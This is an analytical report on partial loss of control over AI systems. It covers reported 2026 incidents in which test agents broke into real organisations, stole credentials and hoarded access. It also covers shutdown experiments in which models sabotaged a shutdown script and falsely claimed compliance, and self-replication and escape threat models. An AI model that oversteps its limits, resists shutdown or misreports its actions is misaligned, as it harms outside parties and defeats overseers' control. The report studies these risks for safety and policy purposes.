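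On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI was not monitoring the test itself. For up to three days, the agents' targets had to protect themselves. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a sealed environment.

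This case is borderline. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, the agents did not try to break out of their test environment, and the order to stop worked before any serious harm. AISI therefore passes the timeliness test, but only because strangers were careful. If the maintainer had approved the code on the first day and other people had installed it, the same monitoring and one-hour response would have been too late. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

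### Anthropic's tests

At the end of July, after searching 141,006 past test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which involved an outside testing partner, had left the models connected.

According to the Hindustan Times, Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A second model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems whose owners were not involved in the test. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

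One could argue that Anthropic never lost control of these models because they did roughly what it had asked. A demolition crew given the wrong address isn't out of control, even if it destroys someone's house. This argument fits Opus 4.7 fairly well. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because the model's reasoning stated that its action would be a real attack on the real internet, and "not okay", before concluding that the setting was staged.

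The argument also overlooks that the ability to stop a system helps only if people find out in time to use it. A foreman who learns about the wrong address can call the crew back. Anthropic found out long afterwards, roughly three months in the earliest case, so nobody could have called off the model while it was deleting records. In those few runs, control failed because people found out too late, as it did at OpenAI. But the failures were isolated, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents built on each other's work as OpenAI's did.

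All these cases come from hacking tests with permissive settings, but there are some signs of milder trouble elsewhere. In October, Anthropic reported several unintended actions by Claude in both tests and ordinary internal use, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It described the real-world impact as minimal, according to Eurasia Review. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes Meta as saying that one of its agents exploited a security flaw in an outside service to get into servers without permission.

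### Where the verdicts split

The table grades the cases under four of the definitions and scales described earlier.

| Case | EU Code of Practice | *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | "Control incident" (NIST, NSA, CISA) | Apollo Research's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Arguable, until OpenAI noticed | No | Yes | Deviation |
| OpenAI: research cluster | Arguable, for about a day | No | Yes | Deviation |
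| AISI | Probably not | No | Yes | Deviation at most |
| Anthropic | Arguable, for single runs | No | Depends on "uninstructed" | Deviation |

The simplest answer comes from the expert review's definition, under which the incidents were not losses of control. The definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, but each of these organisations could end the activity by switching off models it was running itself.

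*The Loss of Control Playbook* defines three degrees of loss of control, and these cases rank no higher than the mildest, Deviation. The Hugging Face intrusion would have had to cost about $1.4 billion to count as Bounded, the next degree, and nothing OpenAI describes suggests damage on that scale. In this case and the others, people could also stop the agents easily once they knew about them.

The US agencies' definition, published after all these events, easily covers most of them, but Anthropic's incidents are less clear. A model that attacks the wrong company because someone left a connection open has arguably followed its instructions, so the action may not be "uninstructed". But Anthropic had clearly meant the models to stay inside the simulation, and the definition includes implicit limits.

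Under the EU Code, the answer depends on what it means to be able to shut down a model "reliably". If it means only that the shutdown command works, OpenAI kept control throughout. If it also means that people would know when to give the command, OpenAI lost control for at least the days of the intrusion. The second reading is better, because being able to shut down a model protects nobody if the people in charge of it don't know that anything is wrong. Even then, the intrusion would be too small to count as a systemic risk under the Code.

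IST uses another scale, where Level 5 is the worst, and places the OpenAI, AISI and first three Anthropic cases at Level 2. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves Level 1 for warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same kind of behaviour. IST argues that the 2026 cases went beyond testing because the agents reached real systems, while AISI sees no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the agents were being tested but reached real servers. It also makes little difference to the grade, because three organisations had found agents taking resources without permission, and several findings of the same kind of behaviour are enough for Level 2. The scale measures how worrying the signs are, so Level 2 does not mean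 two-fifths of the way to losing control.

### The case against calling any of this a loss of control

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as a "warning shot" that showed loss-of-control incidents are now possible, which implies that the intrusion itself wasn't one. Others disagree. Newport quotes the technology reporter Sam Schechner as calling it one of the first real-world examples of a loss-of-control scenario.

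In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that more capable models would inevitably escape human control. They now accept that companies apply basic safeguards less well than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak ones. But according to The Indian Express, they still don't treat the incidents as evidence that humans are losing control of AI. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little sign so far that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

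The incidents are weak evidence about losing control of AI in general. OpenAI found that its models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions. The July agents had got past the weak safeguards on a test, which is very different from getting past a company's best efforts to contain them.

It is less convincing as an argument that nobody lost control of anything. OpenAI could intervene only after 19 July. It also matters little whose goals the agents were pursuing, because Hugging Face's credentials were stolen whether the aim was a test score or something more ambitious. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their assigned problem and started collecting access and information for the group. Others read the same messages and refused to take part, but enough joined in for the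 attack to go ahead.

A better reason to be careful with the phrase "partial loss of control" is that it can shift responsibility away from the company. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University's Refugee Law Lab, told The Indian Express that companies describe their systems as autonomous and hard to control when a harm is spectacular, and as mere tools when it is mundane. Both descriptions have this effect. Saying that OpenAI partially lost control shouldn't excuse it, because the company chose the settings and its staff had seen some of the agents' behaviour weeks earlier.

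### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

The most widely quoted figures suggest that losses like these are common. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with AISI funding, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, according to Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news service relaying the *Guardian*. Eastern Eye (2026) reports a total of more than 1,600 for 2026.

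The Observatory looks for incidents in posts on the social network X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method as a prototype for detecting scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its users don't share. They developed it because laboratory tests can provoke behaviour that might never occur in ordinary use. A post counts if it contains clear evidence that suggests scheming or related conduct. In some recorded cases, AI systems imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission for something. In others, they got around rules requiring a person's approval.

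Few of these incidents would be losses of control on the tests used here. The user generally noticed what the system was doing, since otherwise there would be no post about it, and someone who notices can often stop the system. Even among incidents the user couldn't stop, a total counts an assistant that skipped one approval the same as an attack by 700 agents.

The number of posts is also weak evidence of how often AI systems misbehave. It depends on several things at once:

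incidents recorded = uses of AI × share that go wrong × share that users notice × share that they post on X

The Observatory's count can rise even if AI agents behave exactly as before. It will double if twice as many people start using them. It may also rise after a big news story, because users know what to look for and expect others to be interested. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the publicity could account for some of July's increase.

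The Observatory's total for July was nearly double June's, which implies roughly five incidents a day in June, down from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. AI systems' behaviour probably didn't improve that much in the spring and then worsen again in July. Changes in who was using the systems, what they were using them for, and how many of them posted about it seem at least as likely to explain the swings.

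Some posts may be exaggerated, or describe a system that followed a badly worded instruction, and outsiders rarely have the logs to check. But the Observatory expects its figures to be too low, because an incident is counted only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and reports it publicly. Most of the posts in 2026 came from software developers, and a hospital or bank with the same problem would be much less likely to announce it on X.

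The Observatory is more useful for showing that a type of behaviour occurs outside laboratories at all, which takes only a few well-documented posts. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the policy manager who co-wrote the paper, makes this narrower point when he says that worrying behaviour also appears in wider use.

### What controlled studies had found

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems have the properties that could lead to loss of control, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely.

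The reviewers looked at eight properties and asked three questions about each study: whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Three of them answered separately, and the majority view became the rating. A study with any seriously inadequate answer was rated speculative. A study whose answers mostly called for caution was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what it had found. Only a mostly sound study could be rated highly plausible or highly implausible.

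| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |

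Deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. The two studies on replication had conflicting results. The verdict on situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was the most fragile. It became "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which it describes as a generation behind the leading ones. The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on later models. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, so it doesn't apply to a region that can no longer run its own grid. It may also somewhat overstate the evidence for the theory, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

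Uuk and colleagues found the third question the most weakly supported, because no study gave strong evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory. The incidents of 2026 partly fill this gap. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company to cheat on a test, and AISI watched an agent deceive real people without being told to. Both are better evidence of reward hacking and deception than an artificial exercise, but both happened during tests, and AISI can't say how far its agent believed the situation was fictional.

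Uuk and colleagues think responsible research may never produce strong evidence about the most dangerous properties. The most realistic way to find out whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet and survive there would be to let it try.

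## How do prevention and response apply to the part that is out of control?

Experts on loss of control mostly advise people who still have control. They tell operators to limit an AI system's permissions, monitor what it does and switch it off if it misbehaves. When people have lost control of one part of society, some of this advice no longer works there, though it still applies elsewhere.

Inside the part that is out of control, people can't rely on measures that need the AI's cooperation, such as an order to stop, or on limits the AI can change, such as a spending cap stored on a server it administers. But people outside it own much of what the AI needs. A bank can freeze the account it pays from, a cloud company can stop renting it computers, and a neighbouring utility can ignore its instructions. Ordinary prevention still applies to systems that are still under control, and it becomes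 more urgent if other utilities run the same software.

Some evidence suggests that orders to stop can fail. IST describes experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tried to shut down the computer environment that a model was working in. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials so that it could finish its task. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer in later tests, but some models still did it. These were 2025 models in an artificial setting, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a grid's AI would ignore its operators. The experiments are still a good reason to have a plan that works if the AI disobeys.

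Computing power may be the most useful thing to watch at the edge of the part that is out of control. *Signals in the Noise* points out that a few cloud providers run the most capable models, and that an agent using one of these models has to send the provider a request for each step of its reasoning. The paper proposes monitoring this traffic to detect escaped agents, but a provider that can recognise the traffic can usually refuse it too. This doesn't work on an AI that runs entirely on local machines, as the grid's AI would if the utility hosted it on its own computers, because no cloud provider handles its requests.

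### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend restricting three things that people decide when they install an AI system. They chose these because researchers disagree about which abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, and about what level of each would be too high.

- Deployment context is what the AI is for and where it works. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps the same army to choose targets.
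- Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let the AI affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code.
- Permissions are what the AI may do with its affordances. For example, it might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts, but not to publish them.

Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and be likely to cascade because of complexity or lack of time. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They advise people to work out how a failure could spread to other systems, and to give the AI only the affordances it needs and the minimum permissions for the task. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

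A utility that followed this advice would ask whether the AI that forecasts demand needs to operate switches. If it does, the utility could let it reroute electricity but require an engineer's approval before it cuts power to a hospital. The utility would also stop the AI from opening cloud accounts, since Stix and colleagues warn that an AI could use them to give itself more resources.

Some of these restrictions work better than others after a loss of control. The region can't undo its choice of deployment context by announcing a new one, although other regions can make a different choice. Permissions are fragile because the AI may control the system that enforces them. Limits on affordances are more durable when somebody else supplies the affordances, since an AI with permission to buy electricity can't get any if nobody will sell it. It therefore makes sense to put the most important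 limits in equipment or accounts that people outside the grid control.

Stix and colleagues don't expect their framework to be enough in the long run. As AI becomes more capable, organisations will have stronger reasons to give it broad permissions, and the AI may become able to persuade people to grant more or to get around the limits. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control except a trigger.

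The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error that doesn't come from the AI having the wrong goals. For example, when users asked older GPT models about one rare string of characters, the models explained the unrelated word "distribute". This was harmless in a chatbot, but few people would have thought to test for it.

Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could guarantee that an AI system would never malfunction, so a society in this state should expect to lose control eventually. But a malfunction only becomes a loss of control if people can't correct it in time. Power grids malfunction quite often, and engineers usually fix them. A faulty AI system with no goals of its own won't try to stop people from fixing it. The argument fits case B well, though, because that region already depends on an AI it can't replace, so an ordinary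 fault could be enough to cause a loss of control.

### Which part of the control loop has failed?

People need to know what has failed before they can repair a loss of control. To find out, Barrett and colleagues use STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method based on it that safety engineers use to find hazards. They divide a control loop into four parts: a controller that makes decisions, actuators that carry them out, a controlled process that responds, and sensors that report the result. In the loop they study, people are the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process.

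Several different failures could lead to case C, where the AI ignores an order to stop in one grid:

- If the control room receives a false confirmation, the sensors have failed.
- If the AI is running somewhere that no order can reach, the actuators have failed.
- If the AI receives the order and carries on, the failure is in the controlled process.

Barrett and colleagues give an example of the last kind, an AI that has different goals from those its designers intended and obeys orders only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Such an AI might pass every shutdown drill if a brief shutdown didn't interfere with its goals, and then ignore a real shutdown order that did. Drills are therefore better evidence that the operators are ready than that the AI will obey.

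In case B, where nobody can run the grid without the AI, the human controller has failed. Barrett and colleagues write that a human controller may become inadequate for several reasons, including that people come to depend on an AI because it is so valuable, that it processes information faster than they do, and that regulators may never have set clear safety limits. A better off switch wouldn't help in case B, because the existing one works. More staff would be the wrong fix in a case where the operators wrongly believe the AI has stopped.

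STPA also identifies four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to disconnecting the grid's AI, they are:

- Nobody disconnects it when they need to.
- Somebody disconnects it when they don't need to, such as after a false alarm, and causes a blackout.
- They do it at the wrong time, such as before the replacement operators have arrived or after the AI has copied itself elsewhere.
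- They do it for the wrong length of time, such as by reconnecting it before they have found the fault, or by leaving it off after the hospitals have run out of fuel.

Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid because AI systems can act much faster than people. An emergency plan that covers only how to disconnect the AI addresses the first error and may make the others more likely.

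The study covers only a simple control loop in normal operation. It excludes groups of AI agents that work together and leaves open whether the method would apply to AI far more capable than people. A real grid might use several AI systems, so its engineers would have to extend the analysis.

### When does a loss of control become an emergency?

A region that has found the fault still has to decide how urgently to respond. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the response into detection, escalation and containment, and find serious gaps in each.

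Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and people can modify open-source models with little oversight. Governments and developers also have no agreed list of warning signs.

On escalation, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. If the grid's AI ignored an order, the utility might call its software supplier and the supplier might ask for the logs, while the energy ministry might learn of the incident only from the news. The US agencies' later definition of a control incident helps companies to recognise such an event, but it does not establish when a government should mobilise.

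Delay matters because, according to Somani and colleagues, containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Firewalls and malware detection are essential, they write, but may not be enough. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and share information about who has large amounts of computing power.

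Some organisations have begun to rehearse for loss of control. IST ran two tabletop exercises that involved it, and concluded that there was a real gap in how well people understood its consequences. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response.

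IST's warning levels could fill part of the gap in escalation. There are five levels above a baseline of zero, based on seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The last column of the table matches the levels to partial and full loss of control, terms that IST doesn't use.

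| Level | What IST looks for | Partial or full loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | AI systems operate normally, with no warning signs in research, testing or use | Neither, although case B could look like this |
| 1, low | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests | Neither |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same warning sign | Usually neither, but a small partial loss is possible |
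| 3, high | Similar incidents in different places, two or more warning signs in one system, or signs that grow more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated | Partial losses possible in several places |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or AI systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms | Partial, as in case C |
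| 5, emergency | Control and containment fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale; or an AI system that has pursued misaligned objectives, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure | Partial or full |

The match is loose because the levels don't depend on who could recover control. Case B may stay at the baseline because its AI systems do nothing unusual. Case C could fall under several levels, since it is an isolated incident (Level 2), the AI undermines a safety mechanism (Level 4), and a blackout might cascade through critical infrastructure (Level 5). In case D, the AI systems can block recovery anywhere, but Level 4 may fit better than Level 5 until they do large-scale harm. A loss of control that people can't reverse could therefore be rated lower than a disaster they can recover from, if it hasn't yet caused large-scale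 harm.

IST also describes a threshold above which loss of control is "beyond reversible intervention", because nobody can return the systems to a safe state without destructive measures. This isn't the same as a full loss either, because destructive measures might still restore control. For example, people might regain control of a region's power grid by ripping out its control computers.

The levels are more useful for tracking a growing risk than for deciding when to act. IST warns that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the most serious levels people may have too little time to contain a problem after detecting it. A better trigger for an emergency response would be a failed order to stop an AI that runs an essential service. Officials could check this quickly, without having to establish whether the AI was scheming. Case B would never set off this trigger,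 so it needs regular inspections instead.

### Case C: contain the AI, then replace it

In case C the AI already ignores orders, so the first priority is to keep it from gaining anything that would help it resist.

**Isolation.** People outside the grid can freeze the AI's accounts, cancel its computer rentals, revoke its passwords for other companies' systems and block its remote access to other grids, all without turning off the power. Cutting a data link to the next region doesn't stop electricity from flowing between the two, whereas disconnecting the power lines might cause a blackout. The grid does need some data links, though. If the AI needs weather forecasts to balance supply and demand, cutting them off could destabilise the grid. Engineers need a list of these links before an emergency, because during one the easiest way to compile it may be to ask the AI they are trying to isolate.

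Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether isolation has worked. According to *Signals in the Noise*, public information is a poor way to spot an AI making unexpected connections or copying itself, but detection is much more feasible with a regulator's access to private records.

Engineers need a replacement for the AI before they remove it. This might be the region's own operators, a crew from a neighbouring utility, or simple automatic controls that the AI can't reach. Hospitals and water pumps need generators in case the power fails during the handover.

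Engineers could take the grid back one district at a time, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. This makes sense if the AI is merely unreachable. If it is resisting, retaking the first district would warn it, and it might respond by cutting off the second. The engineers may then do better to prepare every district and retake them all at once. They may also have to replace machines instead of cleaning them. Stix and colleagues mention that ending a Bounded loss of control can involve shutting down or replacing critical servers.

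**Verification.** The engineers then need proof that the AI is gone. Crews can check the switch positions at the substations against what the control room shows. The engineers also need to search for copies of the AI and for accounts it created. They shouldn't rely on what the AI tells them, because in Palisade's experiments some models claimed to have complied even as they described what they had done to prevent the shutdown.

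### Why shutting down can do more harm than waiting

Whether it is wise to skip these steps and cut the AI's power immediately depends on what else would shut down with it.

Suppose the region in case C has no trained operators left, and its hospitals have generator fuel for four days. A crew from elsewhere would need ten days to arrive and learn the network, then two days to restart it. If engineers disconnect the AI today, the blackout lasts 12 days, and the hospitals have no power for eight of them. If they wait until the crew is ready, the blackout lasts two days and the hospitals never lose power.

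Waiting has its own risk, because the AI has ten more days to do something worse. Let r be the chance on any one day that it does, for instance by taking over neighbouring grids, and suppose that this would be as bad as 200 days without hospital power. For small values of r:

expected harm from waiting ≈ 10 × r × 200 = 2,000r

Disconnecting the AI today means losing eight days, while waiting means a loss equivalent to 2,000r days, where r is the daily risk. Waiting is therefore better if r is below 0.4%. If the daily risk is 0.1%, the loss from waiting is equivalent to two days, and the engineers should wait. If it is 2%, the loss is equivalent to about 40 days, and they should disconnect the AI at once, even though that would be terrible.

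The numbers are invented, and nobody in a real emergency would know r to within a factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out any harm the AI is already doing, such as diverting electricity from homes. But it shows that responders should look for evidence that the AI is copying itself or acquiring money, which would raise their estimate of r and favour acting now. Isolating the AI lowers r, sometimes enough to make waiting worthwhile. Preparing before the emergency shortens the blackout, so disconnecting the AI early does less harm.

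### Case B: rebuild the ability to do without the AI

In case B the AI systems obey, so there is little to contain. Isolating them, the response suited to case C, would probably cause the blackout that the region couldn't end by itself. Treating case C like case B would give a disobedient AI years to entrench itself.

To pass the substitution test, the region has to close the gap between the three years it would need to train operators and the four days its hospital fuel would last. If a neighbouring utility agreed to lend its operators, and they learned the network in advance, they might restart the grid within three days, including a day of travel. Alternatively, the region could store two weeks of fuel, which would cover the 12 days an unprepared crew would take. Either measure could put the region back in control of its grid before it had trained any operators of its own.

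This control would be fragile. The neighbours might need their operators at home, especially if they use the same software and it fails everywhere at once. Fuel for hospitals also would not help people whose heating or water depends on the grid. Switching to an older version of the AI would be quicker and might be enough after a bad update, but the older version could have the same fault.

The region therefore still needs its own operators. They could begin by making decisions alongside the AI and comparing the results, and then run one district for an hour in mild weather. Later they could run it for a day, and eventually the whole grid during a winter peak. These drills would also verify the region's progress, since a certificate doesn't show that operators can restart a power station.

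Meanwhile, the region can stop the problem from getting worse. Stix and colleagues' advice to consider cascading failures is especially relevant here, because if the region also gave the same AI control of its water supply, a single fault could take away both.

The main obstacle is likely to be money. A utility that rebuilds this capacity has to pay operators who, on most days, do a job that the AI does better. Managers will be tempted to cut them at every budget review, which may be how the region lost its operators. Cities accept a similar cost when they pay firefighters for time when there are no fires. But a utility that competes on price may not accept this cost unless a regulator requires its competitors to bear it too.

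### Options against an AI that has spread around the world

Containing case C depends on knowing where the AI is. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at technical options that could have a global effect and that the country might be able to use quickly and alone, and he finds none that would be reliable.

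The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Each pulse would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. Even then it might not work, because buildings block much of the pulse, and large data centres may be among the better protected. The detonations could also wreck the power grids that people would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for an attack. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

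Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would still disrupt banking, emergency services and industry. The internet has no central switch. Disabling the system that routes traffic would require control of most of the largest network companies, many of which are outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, since US organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the records would keep much of it working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would find another route. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet.

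Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI systems, either to spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, or to search for copies of it and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but nobody has built them and they could get out of control themselves. An AI with enough freedom to beat the rogue might be too free for people to control, while one with strict limits might lose. The makers of a limited AI could compensate by running it on whole data centres, whereas the rogue might have to use whatever computing power it could find.

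The options could also be combined, with hunting tools removing copies while an internet shutdown keeps new ones from spreading. Vermeer mainly recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand, since coordinated local and national action could be more effective and less destructive than anything one country could do alone.

His pessimism applies much less to a partial loss of control. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and those are the obvious ones to try in case C. They work only if responders know which buildings the AI is running in and reach them before it moves elsewhere.

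## Can a partial loss of control stay partial?

If AI systems in one electricity grid ignore an order to stop (case C), the loss of control might never spread beyond that grid. But the systems might also use the grid to gain money, computers and leverage until nobody could remove them (case D). Some writers on AI risk think partial losses tend to grow like this, because AI systems would seek more power or because each loss makes it harder for people to prevent the next. Others expect people to contain most losses of control, as they do most accidents and crimes.

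Neither side has much direct evidence, because the clearest partial losses so far lasted only days. But their predictions rest on different premises, and recent events provide evidence about some of those premises.

### Would the AI systems try to gain more?

The best-known reason to expect a loss of control to grow is the resource-seeking argument. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, energy and computing power, and an AI system can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. A capable system would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

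*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a more extreme example that Russell and Peter Norvig attribute to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. An AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

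Suppose the operators in case C had told their AI systems to keep the power on at all times. This goal concerns only one grid, but it doesn't limit the systems to using that grid to achieve it. Copying themselves to computers in other regions would help them keep running if there were a fire or if the operators tried to shut them down. Controlling neighbouring grids would give them spare electricity.

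The argument shows that more resources would be useful to an AI system, not that the system would try to get them. For it to try, it would have to plan far enough ahead to see the benefit, and the benefit would have to outweigh the risk. Trying to seize a second grid could provoke a second government, so a cautious system might not try, at least until it was stronger. If the grid's AI ignores orders only because it is running somewhere nobody can reach, it may not plan at all. Russell also thinks designers could avoid the problem by making an AI uncertain about what people want. It would then treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong.

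In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that an organisation would put an AI that pursued its instructions without common sense in charge of anything important, because it would fail at minor tasks first and people would notice. This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters from obviously faulty systems, but it is less reassuring about an AI that passes every shutdown drill because a short pause doesn't interfere with its goals. The argument also depends on companies acting on early failures, and OpenAI's staff saw some of its agents' behaviour weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion but let the tests continue.

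There is some evidence that existing systems seek resources. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script, and some of the Hugging Face agents hoarded access. Both cases fit the argument, since the systems seem to have been pursuing tasks people had given them. But both happened in artificial tests, and the review by Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible".

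### Could they support themselves?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered how AI agents outside anyone's control might build up a large population. The agents would need a copy of a capable model that they could run without its developer's permission, a way to make money, computers to spend it on, and enough secrecy to survive attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but that doesn't mean it is likely or that any existing AI system could do it.

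Such a population would grow only if the agents could pay for new copies faster than people removed old ones. Roughly:

monthly growth = surplus income as a share of running costs − share of copies shut down

Suppose each copy earns 20% more than it costs to run and spends the surplus on running new copies. If the authorities shut down 10% of the copies each month, the population grows by about 10% a month and doubles in just over seven months. If they shut down 30%, it shrinks by about 10% a month. The agents might do a lot of damage before they disappeared, but the loss of control would be temporary.

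The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, so they didn't have to earn money, and OpenAI could switch them off. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that stealing a model is becoming less important to an escaped agent than having access to one, because the most capable systems do more of their reasoning while in use, on a few providers' computers. This gives the providers strong control over agents that need the best models, but that control weakens as more capable models run on local machines.

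An AI that runs a power grid may not need to copy itself, because it already has computers, electricity and a utility that pays the bills. Stix and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether AI systems that survive and adapt on their own must also replicate themselves to cause a loss of control.

Physical supply chains impose another limit. Computers wear out, and the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories that depend on a large network of suppliers. People still do most of the mining, shipping, building and repair work, so if AI systems openly turned against humanity tomorrow, they would soon run short of spare parts.

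This limit is much weaker if the AI systems can keep paying people. A technician who replaces a failed server usually doesn't know what is running on it, and a supplier may not ask who owns the company that placed an order. Capable robots would weaken the limit further. For now, though, AI systems that lost everyone's cooperation would probably struggle to last for years.

### Could losses spread if no AI sought power?

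Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if developers kept AI systems from seeking power. Their argument, which they call gradual disempowerment, starts from the reasons why institutions serve people in the first place. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions need them to take part. If AI systems take over that part, people lose influence in several areas at once:

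- In the economy, companies need fewer workers. People earn a smaller share of total income, so their spending has less effect on what companies produce.
- In culture, AI systems make more of what people read and watch. Ideas can then spread because AI systems keep reproducing them, even if they are bad for people.
- In the state, a government that taxes AI companies and automates its police and administration has less need of its citizens' money, work or consent.

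Losses in one area can then cause losses in the others. People usually use one institution to correct another, as when voters ask the government to regulate companies or journalists expose a corrupt government. But companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence both politics and culture, so people may also lose their means of correcting institutions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't expect the loss to stay in one area, and they think it could become effectively irreversible. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

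Whether a loss would keep spreading depends on how strongly the areas affect each other. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose in one area costs them k units elsewhere, and that each of those costs them another k. The total is:

total loss = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1

If k is 0.5, the total loss levels off at twice the original loss. If k is 0.9, it levels off at ten times the original. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues don't use this formula, and nobody has measured k, but the formula shows that losses can reinforce each other and still remain partial.

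Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives several reasons to think that k is lower than Kulveit and colleagues fear. He objects that they, like Kasirzadeh, include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that slows the decline. People who lose their jobs or autonomy tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier groups.

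Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union, for example, has a long tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. On this view, a loss of control might become extensive in one country without spreading to others.

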